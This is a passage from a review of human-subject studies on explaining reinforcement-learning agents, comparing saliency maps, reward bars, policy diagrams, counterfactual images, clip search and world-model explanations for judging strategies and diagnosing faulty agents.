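| Choosing important objects (total for three agents) | 1.5 | 0.73 | 2.5 | 2.55 |
| Picking the better agent | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Satisfaction after the strategy task (1 to 5) | 3.17 | 3.12 | 3.63 | 3.52 |

Highlights improved people's choice of objects with maps (p = 0.00003) and without them (p = 0.008). They also helped people without maps pick the better agent (p = 0.014), but the gain for people with maps could have been chance (p = 0.18). People who saw highlights were more satisfied after the strategy task, but there was no detectable difference in satisfaction after the agent comparison. People who saw only random clips did hardly better than guessing.

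Adding maps to highlights barely changed any of these scores. Adding them to random clips may have helped people choose between agents (p = 0.062), but it halved the score for choosing objects. For objects, Huber and colleagues tested only whether the maps helped (p = 0.965). A test in the opposite direction would have given about 0.035, so the maps may have misled people when the clips showed ordinary moments.

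The results for the written descriptions favoured the maps more. People who saw highlights and maps scored 2.13, compared with 1.50 for highlights alone, although this difference wasn't quite significant either (p = 0.088). Most of the gain came from people noting that the agent attended mainly to the area around Pacman. The rubric gave a point for this observation for every agent, and the map showed it directly.

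### Why the choice of clips mattered more

Watching highlights rather than random clips made people more likely to name the right goal, such as power pills or blue ghosts. Random clips often show Pacman eating ordinary pills in a corridor, which any of the three agents might do.

The maps were a poor guide to the agent's goals, partly because of how Huber and colleagues made them. They started with the value of the agent's chosen action and worked backwards through the network, dividing that value among the inputs that had produced it. The usual rule divides it in proportion to each input's contribution. If a unit's share is 10 and its three inputs contributed 5, 3 and 2, they receive those amounts. In the later image-processing layers, the researchers gave all 10 to the largest contributor, so the maps highlighted fewer and smaller areas.

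The researchers checked the maps by scrambling the network one layer at a time. The maps changed, so they depended on what the network had learned. But they didn't adequately reflect the final layers, which turn the processed picture into a value for each action. A map for moving left would therefore look much like a map for moving right, and neither would explain why the agent preferred one move to the other.

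People also misread the maps. In pilot studies, some thought an agent was good because its attention was spread over many areas, when it hadn't yet learned what was important. This is a serious mistake for someone deciding whether an agent needs adjustment, because they would take a sign of poor training as evidence that the agent is good.

People who know more about AI may be less likely to make this mistake. Among participants who had taken an AI course or done AI research, those with highlights and maps picked the better agent 2.5 times out of three on average. Those with highlights alone averaged 1.6, but the two groups had only four and five people.

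### Reward bars on selected moments

Reward bars are more direct than saliency maps because they show what the agent expects to gain. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) kept the two ways of choosing moments but replaced the maps with bars. Two groups watched videos, one of highlights and the other of random moments. The other two groups saw a still image of each chosen moment with reward bars below it, because the bars take time to read and change from one state to the next.

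After screening, 127 people had to work out the preferences of four cars on a simulated highway, and another 159 did the same for three Pacman agents. The car called Fast and Furious, for example, earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the right-most lane. For each pair of rewards, participants said whether the agent prioritised one, prioritised the other or was indifferent, so a random guess would be right a third of the time.

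The Pacman agents' preferences were harder to define. An agent with the ordinary rewards earned 1 point for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and at least 20 for a blue ghost, but it concentrated on normal pills because there were so many. Before discounting, a hundred normal pills are worth 100 points and all four power pills together only 20. Septon and colleagues therefore determined each agent's preferences by watching its actions and Q-values over several full games.

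Most of the benefit came from the bars. In both games, each group with bars identified preferences more accurately than each group without them, with p-values below 0.02 on the highway and below 0.001 in Pacman. Highlight videos led to more accurate answers than random videos in Pacman (p = 0.002) but not on the highway. When people had bars, showing highlights instead of random moments made no significant difference in either game.

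Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well. Participants had to judge which reward the agent valued more, and the bars showed the value of each reward. In Pacman, the researchers also used the same kind of values to determine the correct answers. Participants could therefore do well by comparing the heights of the bars, without knowing much about how the agent behaved.

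The researchers report two cases in which highlights seemed to help when an agent's preferences were close in strength. For Fast and Furious, people who saw highlights and bars were right 55 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for those who saw random moments and bars. Based on the published margins of error, the p-value for that gap is about 0.2. The other case was a Pacman agent that slightly preferred blue ghosts to normal pills. People who saw highlights and bars were right 31 per cent of the time, and those who saw only highlights were right 30 per cent of the time. The bars therefore made almost no difference, and neither group did better than guessing.

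### Risk estimates on a diagram of the policy

In *xSRL*, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) used a diagram instead of clips as their overview. Their agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. They attacked it by forcing it to take harmful actions in high-risk states, then protected it with one of three patches. AdvExRL and RRL-MF used a separate safety policy, while SQRL trained the agent for the task and for safety together.

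The local explanation gave two numbers for a single moment: the agent's expected reward and the expected cost of breaking the safety rules. The global explanation was a diagram that grouped similar states into boxes, described each box in English, and showed the agent's likely actions as arrows. The combined explanation, called xSRL, added the two numbers to each box. If the agent had a separate safety policy, xSRL also showed whether each action came from that policy or the ordinary one.

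The number in a box is an average, which can hide a few high-risk states. A box containing 90 states with a risk of 0.1 and 10 with a risk of 0.9 will show 0.18.

The researchers ran three user studies, one for each kind of explanation. Each study covered all three patches, which made nine conditions with 30 people in each. Everyone watched the agent succeed without an attack, fail under attack, and succeed under attack with a patch. For both the unpatched and the patched agent, they then said what it would probably do in a high-risk state, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely. They also chose the safer of the two.

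| Judgement | Local | Diagram | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three questions, unpatched agent | 48% | 60% | 60% |
| Three questions, patched agent | 69% | 74% | 77% |
| Choosing the safer agent | 70% | 84% | 81% |

The diagram seems to have been much more useful than the local numbers, at least for the unpatched agent. But only one of the three questions asked people to predict whether an agent would succeed, and the main results average it with the other two, so they don't show how well people made that prediction. Participants may also have learned the answer from the videos, where they had already watched the unpatched agent fail and the patched one succeed. A group without explanations would have shown how much people learned from the videos alone.

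Shefin and colleagues conclude that the combined explanation was the most effective, which overstates their results. The combined explanation tied with the diagram for the unpatched agent and did slightly worse when people chose the safer agent. For the patched agent, people gave 209 correct answers out of 270 with the combined explanation and 199 with the diagram. A difference that small could easily be chance (p is about 0.3 if we treat every answer as independent).

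The advantage also came entirely from people who saw the RRL-MF patch. For AdvExRL, the combined explanation led to one more correct answer than the diagram, and for SQRL one fewer. The published score for the diagram with RRL-MF is 40.2 per cent, which would make the combined explanation look far better for that patch. But this is probably a misprint, because the overall average implies about 68 per cent.

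The combined diagrams were not very accurate either. They predicted the agent's action correctly 63 per cent of the time when there was no attack or patch, but only 32 to 34 per cent for the patched agents. Someone could therefore have read a diagram correctly and still been wrong about the agent's next action.

### Did adding a second component help?

The table compares the combined explanation with the better of its two parts. Reward bars and maps have to be shown with particular moments, so in the first two studies, "reward bars" or "maps" alone means that people saw them with randomly chosen moments of the agent's behaviour.

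| Study | Judgement | Better single component | Its score | Score with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huber and colleagues | Picking the better agent | Highlights | 70% | 71% |
| Huber and colleagues | Choosing important objects | Highlights | 2.5 | 2.55 |
| Huber and colleagues | Describing the strategy | Highlights | 1.50 | 2.13 |
| Septon and colleagues | Preferences of Fast and Furious | Reward bars | 44% | 55% |
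| Shefin and colleagues | Questions on the unpatched agent | Diagram | 60% | 60% |
| Shefin and colleagues | Questions on the patched agent | Diagram | 74% | 77% |
| Shefin and colleagues | Choosing the safer agent | Diagram | 84% | 81% |

None of the three studies clearly shows that adding the second component made people more accurate. The Fast and Furious result overstates the benefit of the combination, because Septon and colleagues found no significant gain across all their agents. Most of the benefit came from the overview in two of the studies and from the local explanation in the other.

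However, the studies were too small to rule out a useful benefit. When people picked the better Pacman agent, adding maps to highlights raised accuracy by about one percentage point, with a margin of error from a loss of about 13 points to a gain of about 15. The written descriptions are the best sign that a combination might help, but confirming that result would take a larger study with a rubric that doesn't reward people for repeating what the map displays.

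### Video, attention and the kind of question

Local explanations are harder to use in video. Pacman chose a new action 7.5 times a second in the videos, and the green patches moved with it, so viewers had to follow the game and the map at once. They could pause, but one viewer still complained that the green area was hard to see. In the tank experiment, people could study each map as a still image.

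Still images can also make it harder to see how an agent moves. One participant who watched highlight videos noticed that the power-pill agent would eat a power pill "and turn around", which is hard to tell from a single frame. The people who saw highlights and reward bars in Septon and colleagues' study had no video, so they lost part of what may have made highlights useful in Pacman. We therefore don't know from this study what would happen if people could watch the clip first and then pause on the important moment to read the bars.

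The Pacman summaries contained only about 14 seconds of play for each agent, and longer videos could change the result in either direction. More time might let people make sense of the maps, but it would also let them learn more from the clips alone, so the maps would add less.

People may also ignore a second explanation if the first seems sufficient. Even in the groups that saw the maps' green highlighting, fewer than a third of the reasons participants gave for their answers about strategy mentioned it, and the share was smaller still when they compared agents. The maps came closest to helping with that comparison when the clips were random and people had little other information. Huber and colleagues suggest that people who already had a good summary had less reason to rely on maps they found hard to interpret. They propose showing the summary first and adding a map only when the user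 asks for one.

Which component helps most probably depends mainly on the question people are asked. In each study, the component that came closest to showing the answer did best. Reward bars show which rewards an agent values, and they did best when people had to rank those rewards. The diagram follows the agent from start to finish, and it did best when people had to say whether the agent would arrive safely. Highlights show how an agent plays when its choices matter most, and they did best when people had to pick the better player. When one component nearly gives the answer, the other can add little.

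Combining summaries with explanations is most likely to help when a question can't be answered without both. For example, someone working out how to repair the Fear-water frog would need clips to see that it stalls and reward bars to see why. Participants in these three studies were not asked what they would change about an agent.

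## Detecting faulty agents

In four experiments, researchers showed people an agent with a known fault and asked them to find the fault or say which of two agents had it. In two, people received a ready-made explanation. In another, they could search for clips, and in the fourth they went through a fixed series of questions.

### Hint pixels in Breakout

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) tested whether saliency maps could expose an agent that plays well for the wrong reason. They added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen in three Atari games. For the agents they called overfit, these pixels showed the move an expert agent would most probably make, so an agent could copy the expert without looking at the rest of the game. The control agents saw random values there and had to learn from the game itself. After training, both kinds scored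 at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play.

They made the maps by blurring one patch of the screen at a time, and scored each patch with this formula:

S = ½ · ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

Here *I* is the original image, *I′* is the blurred one, and π gives the network's score for each action, just before the network turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose three actions have scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and blurring the hint pixels changes these to 0.5, 1.5 and 0.5. The differences are 1.5, −0.5 and 0, so the saliency is ½ × (2.25 + 0.25) = 1.25. If blurring a brick changes only the first score, lowering it to 1.9, the brick's saliency is 0.005.

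The participants were 31 students, whom the researchers describe as non-experts. They watched an overfit agent and a control agent play Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. Each time, they said which agent had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Video alone | Video with saliency |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Overfit agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

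With the maps, 21 people (67.7 per cent) also said that the overfit agent relied mainly on the hint pixels, but only 18 chose the control agent as more robust. At least three people therefore identified the source of the problem without choosing the more robust agent.

The baseline is fairly weak, because the students who saw the maps had already watched the play once in the plain videos. Greydanus and colleagues don't report a significance test, and readers can't run one from the published percentages, which don't show how many students switched answers in each direction. The p-value would be about 0.02 if seven students switched to the right answer and none switched away from it, but about 0.09 if ten switched to it and three switched away.

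A saliency map was also well suited to this fault, because it shows which parts of the screen matter to the agent, and the hint pixels are all in one place. The map would be much less useful for an agent like Fear-water, whose fault was the size of a penalty.

### Checking what a saliency map seems to show

Greydanus and colleagues also used the maps to interpret agents without a planted fault. Their Pong agent won over 95 per cent of its games, often with a shot its opponent couldn't return. As it lined up the shot, the map highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked against this predictable opponent, and that it was not robust. This is plausible, but they don't report testing the agent against a different opponent.

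Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found that researchers seldom run such checks. They collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps, and only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence. They then tested three claims of their own by changing the game and seeing whether the map changed as the claim predicted:

- In Breakout, the map highlighted a gap in the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at such tunnels. The highlighting should then have followed the tunnel when they moved the bricks sideways. Instead, it became weaker when they moved the bricks left and stronger when they moved them right.
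- In Amidar, a maze game, the map highlighted the displayed score, as if the agent were using it as a guide. Replacing the score with false numbers changed how much reward the agent collected, but the highlighting hardly changed.
- Enemies in Amidar seemed to become more salient as they approached the player. Moving them closer or further away made almost no difference.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring ideas about an agent but cannot establish them. Their results support this, though they don't show that the maps were simply wrong. The false scores affected the agent's play, so the map had correctly marked the score as something that mattered, but it didn't show how the score mattered. The Breakout agent might also aim at tunnels only in the part of the wall where it usually makes them.

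This objection is weaker for the hint-pixel experiment, where people mainly needed to know which location the agent relied on, and the researchers knew from the training that the location shown was correct. But a person examining an unfamiliar agent would have to check the location, for example by scrambling the pixels there to see whether the agent still played well. Experience alone may not protect people from the mistake, since researchers made the 46 claims.

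### Images in which the agent would act differently

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, used an explanation that shows a change to the game directly. Their program takes a screen from Space Invaders and generates a similar one in which the agent would choose a different action. It works roughly as follows:

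1. One network compresses the screen into a short code. Its training discourages it from keeping any information that would reveal the agent's choice of action.
2. A second network learns to rebuild the screen from this code and the agent's action probabilities. Details that affect the agent's choice therefore have to come from the probabilities.
3. To explain a decision, the program adjusts its representation of the agent's internal state until another action becomes the preferred one. It then gives the new probabilities to the second network, which draws the changed screen.
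4. The user sees the original screen, the changed screen and a third image that highlights the differences.

The researchers trained a faulty agent that couldn't see the green ship it controlled. They had tried other faults, but people spotted them too easily. For example, an agent that couldn't see half the screen stayed in the other half. The agent that couldn't see its ship scored almost as well on average as the normal one. Because the ship's position couldn't affect this agent's choices, the ship never moved in any of the images generated for the agent.

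The 60 participants were not experts in machine learning, and about half were undergraduates. They played the game for five minutes, watched one full game by each agent, and said which agent was malfunctioning and what it couldn't see: the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. They then studied explanations of ten decisions by each agent and ticked the objects the agent seemed to pay attention to. Finally, they saw a chart of their own ticks and answered the same questions again.

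Thirty participants saw generated images, and the other 30 saw real ones. The program found the real images by searching 25 million recorded frames. Among the frames in which the agent had acted differently than in the original, it selected the one closest to the original in the agent's internal representation.

| Answer | Generated images: before | Generated images: after | Real images: before | Real images: after |
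|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the faulty agent | 17 | 27 | 19 | 14 |
| Chose the normal agent | 10 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Couldn't tell | 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Named the exact fault | 0 | 18 | 0 | 5 |

The generated images helped a great deal. After the explanations, 90 per cent of the people who saw generated images chose the faulty agent, compared with 47 per cent of those who saw real images. The generated-image group also named the fault more often. Only five people named it after seeing real images, and guessing both answers would have produced about four. Differences this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p is about 0.001 for both results).

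Olson and colleagues take the results for real images as a sign that no explanation is better than a bad one. That is a little too strong. The fall from 19 to 14 could easily be chance, and the number who chose the wrong agent stayed at nine. The real images seem to have made people less sure, not more wrong. (One passage in the paper says that both kinds of image significantly improved identification, but the paper's own counts contradict this for the real ones.)

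The real images were probably confusing because they changed too much. Even among 25 million frames, the closest match might have many more aliens or come from a newly restarted game. In one example, the ship moved, which hid the fault that people were looking for. The generated images looked less realistic, with an average rating of 4.0 out of 6 in a separate study, compared with 5.0 for real screens. But they left most of the screen unchanged, so the viewer could see which changes mattered.

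Before the explanations, none of the 60 participants named both the right agent and the right fault, although about seven or eight would have if everyone had guessed at random. The videos alone must therefore have misled people about the fault. One person, for instance, noticed more damage on the ship's side of the barriers and thought that the agent couldn't see them.

Two features of the study suggest that the explanations would be less successful elsewhere. The researchers trained the faulty agent's image generator with a special setting so that the images would show obvious changes, and someone who didn't know which agent was faulty couldn't do this. The fault was also a missing input, which this kind of explanation is particularly good at revealing.

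### Searching for clips with ASQ-IT

Olson and colleagues chose the decisions and the alternative actions themselves, partly because many alternatives produced no visible change. ASQ-IT, the search tool that Amitai and colleagues developed, leaves the choice to the user, who builds each query from menus. A query for the simulated highway has three parts:

- The start describes the first frame, such as "lane 1, behind another car".
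- The end describes the last frame, such as "lane 4".
- The constraint concerns what happens in between. The user can require a condition to stay constant, to change, or to change into another condition.

The tool translates each query into a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. If the condition *c* must change between the start *s* and the end *e*, the formula is

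(s ∧ c) ∧ F ¬c ∧ F G e

The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", F means "at some point" and G means "from then on". Both *s* and *c* must be true at the start of the clip, *c* must become false at some point, and *e* must be true at the end. Suppose a car starts in lane 1 behind another car, pulls out into the empty lane 2, and ends up in lane 4. The clip matches if the user asked for "behind" to change, but not if they asked for it to stay constant, because the car had a clear road for part of the way.

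The researchers chose menus after pilot studies in which people wrote their own questions. Many of these questions were too vague for a program to use, such as one about the frog in Frogger taking time before it jumps on a log. The highway menus still allow 30,000 different queries.

The researchers' first study tested whether laypeople could understand the queries. Forty people recruited online had about ten minutes of training and could then experiment with the tool. They answered six multiple-choice questions in which they matched queries to videos or written descriptions. On every question, participants did significantly better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and about 90 per cent were right on four of the six.

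Two kinds of error accounted for about 90 per cent of the wrong answers. Some people mixed up the positions of the cars, such as "behind" and "in front of". Others misunderstood the constraint, usually by ignoring it. Both errors could matter a good deal in a search for faults. A person who suspects that the agent misbehaves behind other cars, but searches for clips of it in front of them, may see normal driving and wrongly dismiss the suspicion.

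Unlike this first study, the second asked participants to find a fault. Its 13 participants were graduate students who had all taken at least one course in AI or machine learning, so they were not laypeople. As described earlier, four of the eight ASQ-IT users named the trigger for the car's collisions, compared with one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users. A gap at least this large would be quite likely even if the tools were equally good (p is about 0.6).

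The students' behaviour is more informative than their scores. In an earlier task, a different car suddenly began to favour the top lane, and the students had to choose what triggered the change from four options. All eight ASQ-IT users eliminated the wrong options and found the right one, in most cases as soon as they searched for it. The HIGHLIGHTS users had to wait for a relevant clip to appear, and relied mainly on which option they had seen most often.

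On the main task, one successful student suspected that the fault occurred when a car was in lane 2 and directly above another car. The student searched for that combination, then for cars above others in any lane, and then for cars in lane 2 in any position. Only the combination produced the fault consistently. The last two searches mattered because they could have shown that the suspected trigger was too narrow.

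Users who could search freely didn't always run this kind of test. One ASQ-IT user became more confident in an answer that was only partly right, which Amitai and colleagues attributed to confirmation bias. The tool also can't show how the agent would handle a situation missing from the recordings. If a search returns nothing, the agent may avoid the situation, or the situation may simply never have arisen.

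### After-action review

A group at Oregon State University tried giving people a procedure to follow. The US Army developed after-action review as a way for soldiers to discuss a training exercise once it is over. Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”*, adapted it for judging reinforcement-learning agents and tested it in a qualitative study. The procedure has seven steps, shared between a facilitator and one or more people assessing the agent:

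1. The facilitator explains the rules of the task.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
3. For each decision, the facilitator reviews what was supposed to happen.
4. The assessor says what did happen.
5. The assessor says why it happened.
6. The assessor writes down what they have learned from that decision.
7. After the last decision, the assessor draws together what they have learned from all of them.

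Dodge, Khanna and colleagues later found that people could use the procedure, along with explanations showing the agent's predictions, to prove some of those predictions wrong. Participants also said it helped them organise their thoughts. But these findings couldn't show how much people would have noticed without the procedure.

Khanna and colleagues tested that in a controlled experiment with 65 people. All had played strategy games for at least ten hours, but none had taken a course in AI or machine learning. The agent played a custom StarCraft II game in which two sides send troops down two lanes to attack each other's bases.

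Everyone received the same explanation, a diagram of the moves the agent had considered, with the troops it predicted after each move and its estimated chance of winning. The diagrams for two decisions contained ten errors in total. The errors had arisen naturally in training, but the researchers exaggerated some because people in pilot studies rarely found them. One error was a prediction that two soldiers of a certain type would appear in the next round, although the only building that could make them produced one per round. In another, the agent estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent after one move and 0.1 per cent after an almost identical one.

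Both groups predicted the agent's move, watched what it did and looked for problems in the diagram. After each move, the comparison group said only what the agent had done. The review group also said why they thought it had done it and what they would change. The review group answered similar questions about each problem they reported and could label it. They also had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another, while the comparison group could move around freely.

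| Measure | Review group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall (share of the ten errors found) | 0.233 | 0.080 |
| Precision (errors found per problem reported) | 0.179 | 0.116 |

The procedure clearly helped. The difference in recall is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001), and for each of the ten errors, more people found it in the review group than in the other group. The evidence for better precision is weaker (p = 0.046). Khanna and colleagues also state that the review group were almost six times as likely to find any given error, but this figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when read as a ratio of probabilities. Judging by the recall scores, the review group found about three times as many errors as the other group.

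Even so, people who followed the procedure found the equivalent of only 2.3 errors out of ten, and most of the problems they reported didn't match any of the ten. The scoring partly explains these results. The researchers told participants that anything they considered a problem was a problem, but gave credit only for the ten known errors. A sensible complaint about the agent's strategy would therefore have lowered a person's precision.

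The experiment also doesn't show which part of the procedure helped. The review group had more questions, a fixed order and labels, and they spent significantly longer on both decisions. The extra time could account for some of the benefit, although getting people to keep looking may be one of the main ways a good procedure helps. People whose labels referred to ideas about AI, to counting or to the game tended to find more errors, but they may have understood the diagram better to begin with.

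### Content, choice and procedure

Olson and colleagues provide the best evidence that an explanation's content matters. Both of their groups examined the same moments, answered the same questions and had no control over what they saw, yet one kind of image was far more useful than the other. The most successful explanations came close to displaying the fault itself, as the reward bars did for the eight people who noticed the tank agent's excessive penalties. But displaying the fault was not enough in the StarCraft experiment, where the diagrams contained a lot of information and people missed most of the ten errors shown in them.

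The same experiment is the best evidence for a fixed procedure, because both groups had the same content. It also counts somewhat against the idea that people do best when they choose what to look at, since the group with less freedom found more errors. However, both groups were exploring the same limited diagram, whereas students in the highway experiment needed to choose because the clips HIGHLIGHTS had picked might not contain the evidence that would settle the question.

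Amitai and colleagues' comparison can't separate the benefit of choosing clips from the benefit of seeing better ones, because the ASQ-IT users had both. A study could separate them by recording the clips each person requests and showing them, in the same order, to someone who can't control the search. If the second person did just as well, the advantage would come from the clips. The successful student's searches suggest that choice is most useful to people who already know how to test an idea. Laypeople might need a procedure that prompts them to look for clips that could prove them wrong.

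All four experiments also made the judgement easier than it would be in practice. Olson and colleagues told people that one of the two agents had a malfunction, Amitai and colleagues told them that the car's behaviour changed, and Khanna and colleagues told them that the agent would lose. Greydanus and colleagues asked which of two agents was more robust. Nobody had to decide whether a single agent, which might be sound, needed adjustment, so the experiments don't show how often these explanations would lead people to find fault with a sound agent.

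## Working out why an agent failed

Once an agent has visibly failed, people need to find the cause, and if they can't retrain the agent, they need a cause they can do something about. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) designed an explanation for people in this position. The explanation is a picture of how the surroundings would have had to look for the agent to do what the user expected.

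### Predicting forwards and backwards

Some agents learn a world model, a neural network that predicts how the environment will change after an action. Such an agent can practise on its own predictions, so it needs less experience of the real environment. Singh and colleagues started with DreamerV3, an agent of this kind. Its forward world model estimates

Pr(s′ | s, a)

which is the probability of each possible next state *s′* after action *a* in state *s*. The researchers added a reverse world model, which estimates

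Pr(s | s′, a)

or how likely each earlier state is, given the action and the state that followed. To train it, they took the agent's recorded experience, removed the rewards, reversed the order and paired each image with the action that had led to it. The network then learned to reproduce the image that came before.

An explanation takes three steps:

1. The user picks a moment and names the action they expected.
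2. The forward model predicts the state that this action would have led to.
3. The reverse model works back from that state to an earlier one in which the agent should have preferred the expected action. The user compares this picture with what the agent actually faced.

The agents in the study made coffee in a small world based on Minecraft. The recipes were fictional, with ingredients such as lava and milk straight from a cow, so that participants couldn't rely on common sense. In one scenario, the researchers moved an object that the recipe required. Suppose they moved the stove, which had been in the same corner throughout training. The agent carries its ingredients to that corner, finds no stove and walks away. The user asks why it didn't start cooking. The forward model predicts the result of cooking, and the reverse model generates the scene that normally comes before that result,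 with a stove in the corner. Comparing this scene with the real snapshot shows that the agent relied on the stove being there.

If both models were perfect, predicting forwards and then backwards would often just return the agent's current state. The method can produce a different state because both models were trained only on the original kitchen, so they fill in what they learned to expect there. Singh and colleagues argue that this reveals expectations that an explainer trained separately from the agent would struggle to approximate. But the explanation also depends on how well the models were trained. They may predict badly in situations the agent rarely visited, and world models tend to lose information about parts of the environment that don't matter to the policy. Wenninghoff and Schwammberger, in *Interpretable World Model Imaginations as Deep Reinforcement Learning Explanation*,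 point out that the performance of agents like Dreamer also depends on how faithful the world model is. A flawed model could therefore cause a failure and also distort the explanation of it.

As Singh and colleagues describe it, the procedure also never runs the policy on the generated state to check that the agent would choose the expected action there.

### Four failed recipes

Singh and colleagues recruited 70 people online and randomly assigned 37 of them to receive explanations. All participants knew that the robot had failed or worked inefficiently and that something in its environment had changed, so they didn't have to notice the problem themselves. For each of four scenarios, they watched a video and saw four snapshots, one from the moment the robot left the best route and three from random moments. The explanation group also saw a generated image beside each snapshot.

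Participants named the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four phrases describing what had happened to it. Someone guessing would get both right about 6 per cent of the time.

| What the researchers changed | Correct with explanation | Correct without | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed a non-essential object | 27% | 3% | 0.006 |
| Moved an essential object | 86% | 33% | 0.00001 |
| Obstructed an essential object | 62% | 27% | 0.003 |
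| Removed an essential object | 84% | 42% | 0.0003 |
| All four scenarios | 65% | 27% | < 0.00001 |

This result supports the first of the researchers' four hypotheses, that explanations help people find the cause of a failure. The gains are large and appear in every scenario. Still, almost three-quarters of the people with explanations gave the wrong answer when the missing object was non-essential. They had little reason to suspect an object that the recipe didn't require.

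The results also supported the other three hypotheses. The explanation group was more satisfied (p = 0.004), reported more trust (p = 0.034) and found the task less demanding (p = 0.0001). Time per scenario did not differ significantly (3.55 minutes with explanations and 3.68 without).

The evidence on trust is the weakest of the four. The published figures for accuracy and time match one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. If the trust test was also one-sided, the usual two-sided version would give a p-value of about 0.07. At least one of the trust questions asked about "the tool", so participants may have been rating the error report instead of the robot. (Whether more trust in a robot that has just failed four times would be a good thing is a separate matter.)

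The lower workload is more surprising, because reward bars had increased mental demand in the tank experiment. The task may explain the difference. Participants in the coffee study had to identify what had changed, and the explanation showed them something close to the original scene next to the altered one. Participants without the explanation had to infer the kitchen's original state from the robot's behaviour.

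The study did not compare the generated images with ordinary screenshots from training, which might have helped just as much. The control group had no substitute for the original scene, so the results show that seeing the agent's expectations helps people, but not that they need a reverse world model to see them. If an agent had been trained in many kitchens, a screenshot would be harder to choose because there would be no single original scene. The reverse model might be more useful in that case, but the researchers deliberately trained each agent in one fixed kitchen so that it would fail when something changed.

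Participants also had help that a real user might not have. The researchers knew where each agent had gone wrong and which action would have been correct, and they used that knowledge to generate the images. In a real kitchen, users would have to pick the moment and the action themselves.

### Explaining a choice by its rewards

The same group had already developed a method that explains an agent's choice by the rewards and penalties that shaped it. They first released it in 2022, and Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, report two user studies of it. The method trains an extra model, called an influence predictor, for each source of reward. Each predictor learns from the agent's own experience but sees only the rewards from its source *c*:

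U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ · max U_c(s′, b)

The bars around *r_c* remove the minus sign from penalties, so the result measures how strong an influence is, whether good or bad. In the simpler of the two studies, γ was 0.5 and the penalty for stepping on a dangerous object was 1 point. Ideally, the step onto the object has an influence of 1, the step before it 0.5, and the step before that 0.25. Influence therefore largely measures how near the danger is. The formula assumes that every later move heads towards the object, so a path can score highly for danger even if the agent would never touch the object.

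When a user asks why the agent didn't do something else, the program simulates both paths, compares the influences along them, and then fills in a sentence template. For example, a user might read that going down would take the agent through an area influenced by dangerous blue obstacles, and that going up feels safer.

Unlike reward decomposition, influence predictors do not change the agent. This makes them easier to add, but they can point to a different action from the one they are supposed to explain. When Alabdulkarim and colleagues combined the predictors' scores to choose an action, the result matched the agent's choice 72 per cent of the time in the simpler game and 73 per cent in the harder one. In the simpler game, agreement was 83 per cent or higher when at least one influence was strong.

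In the first user study, 81 people predicted whether an agent would go up or down on its way to a green square. In the first round, the researchers decided which objects were dangerous only after each person had answered, so that everyone's first prediction was wrong. People then received one of three explanations or just saw the correct answer, and made two more predictions.

| Explanation | Both predictions correct |
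|---|---|
| Influence-based sentence | 86% |
| Average Q-value of each path | 67% |
| Heatmap of the agent's values | 63% |
| None | 55% |

Only the difference between the influence-based sentences and no explanation was statistically significant. Each group had only about 20 people, so the study could easily have missed a real advantage of the sentences over Q-values or heatmaps.

The second study had 96 participants and a harder game, in which an agent called Jade searched for a diamond. The researchers made trees look like rocks and zombies look like ducks, so people could not use what they knew about Minecraft. The explanation listed what Jade would prioritise after the action it chose, and what it would have had to take into account after the alternative. Correct predictions rose from 41 per cent before the explanation to 72 per cent after it. They stayed at 28 per cent among people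 who saw only the agent's estimated value for each option, and fell from 38 to 34 per cent among those with no explanation.

People who saw the influence-based explanation were also better at ranking the factors behind each choice. This is weaker evidence of understanding, because the explanation had already listed the most important factors. One participant answered every question correctly but still complained that they didn't know what Jade's goal was.

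The ratings were less favourable than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports that people found the explanations more understandable, satisfying, complete, useful and accurate. In the first study, people rated the influence-based sentences significantly higher than heatmaps on three qualities, but higher than Q-values only for being understandable. In the second, ratings differed significantly only on the amount of detail. Trust was the only quality for which these explanations did not have the highest average in either study.

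The agents in these studies had made choices that a user might not expect, but they hadn't failed, and participants had to predict the agent's next choice. The results are therefore evidence that naming the relevant rewards helps people anticipate what an agent will do. Anticipating an agent may be useful in diagnosing a failure, but it isn't the same task.

### Changing the kitchen or changing the agent

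A person who knows why the coffee robot failed could change its surroundings or ask its developers to change the robot. The changes to the agent in this table are illustrations, and the researchers did not try them.

| What happened | Change to the environment | Possible change to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| A non-essential object disappeared | Put it back | Train the agent with and without the object |
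| An essential object moved | Move it back | Train with the object in different places |
| Something obstructed an essential object | Clear the way | Train the agent to get round obstacles |
| An essential object disappeared | Replace it | Perhaps none, if the recipe is impossible without it |

In the first and last rows, the correct diagnosis is that an object is missing. The object missing in the last row is an essential ingredient, so even a perfectly good agent would fail without it. The one missing in the first row is not essential, so an agent that fails without it has learned to depend on something irrelevant. The failure in the first row is therefore much better evidence that the agent needs adjustment, but participants did worst on that row.

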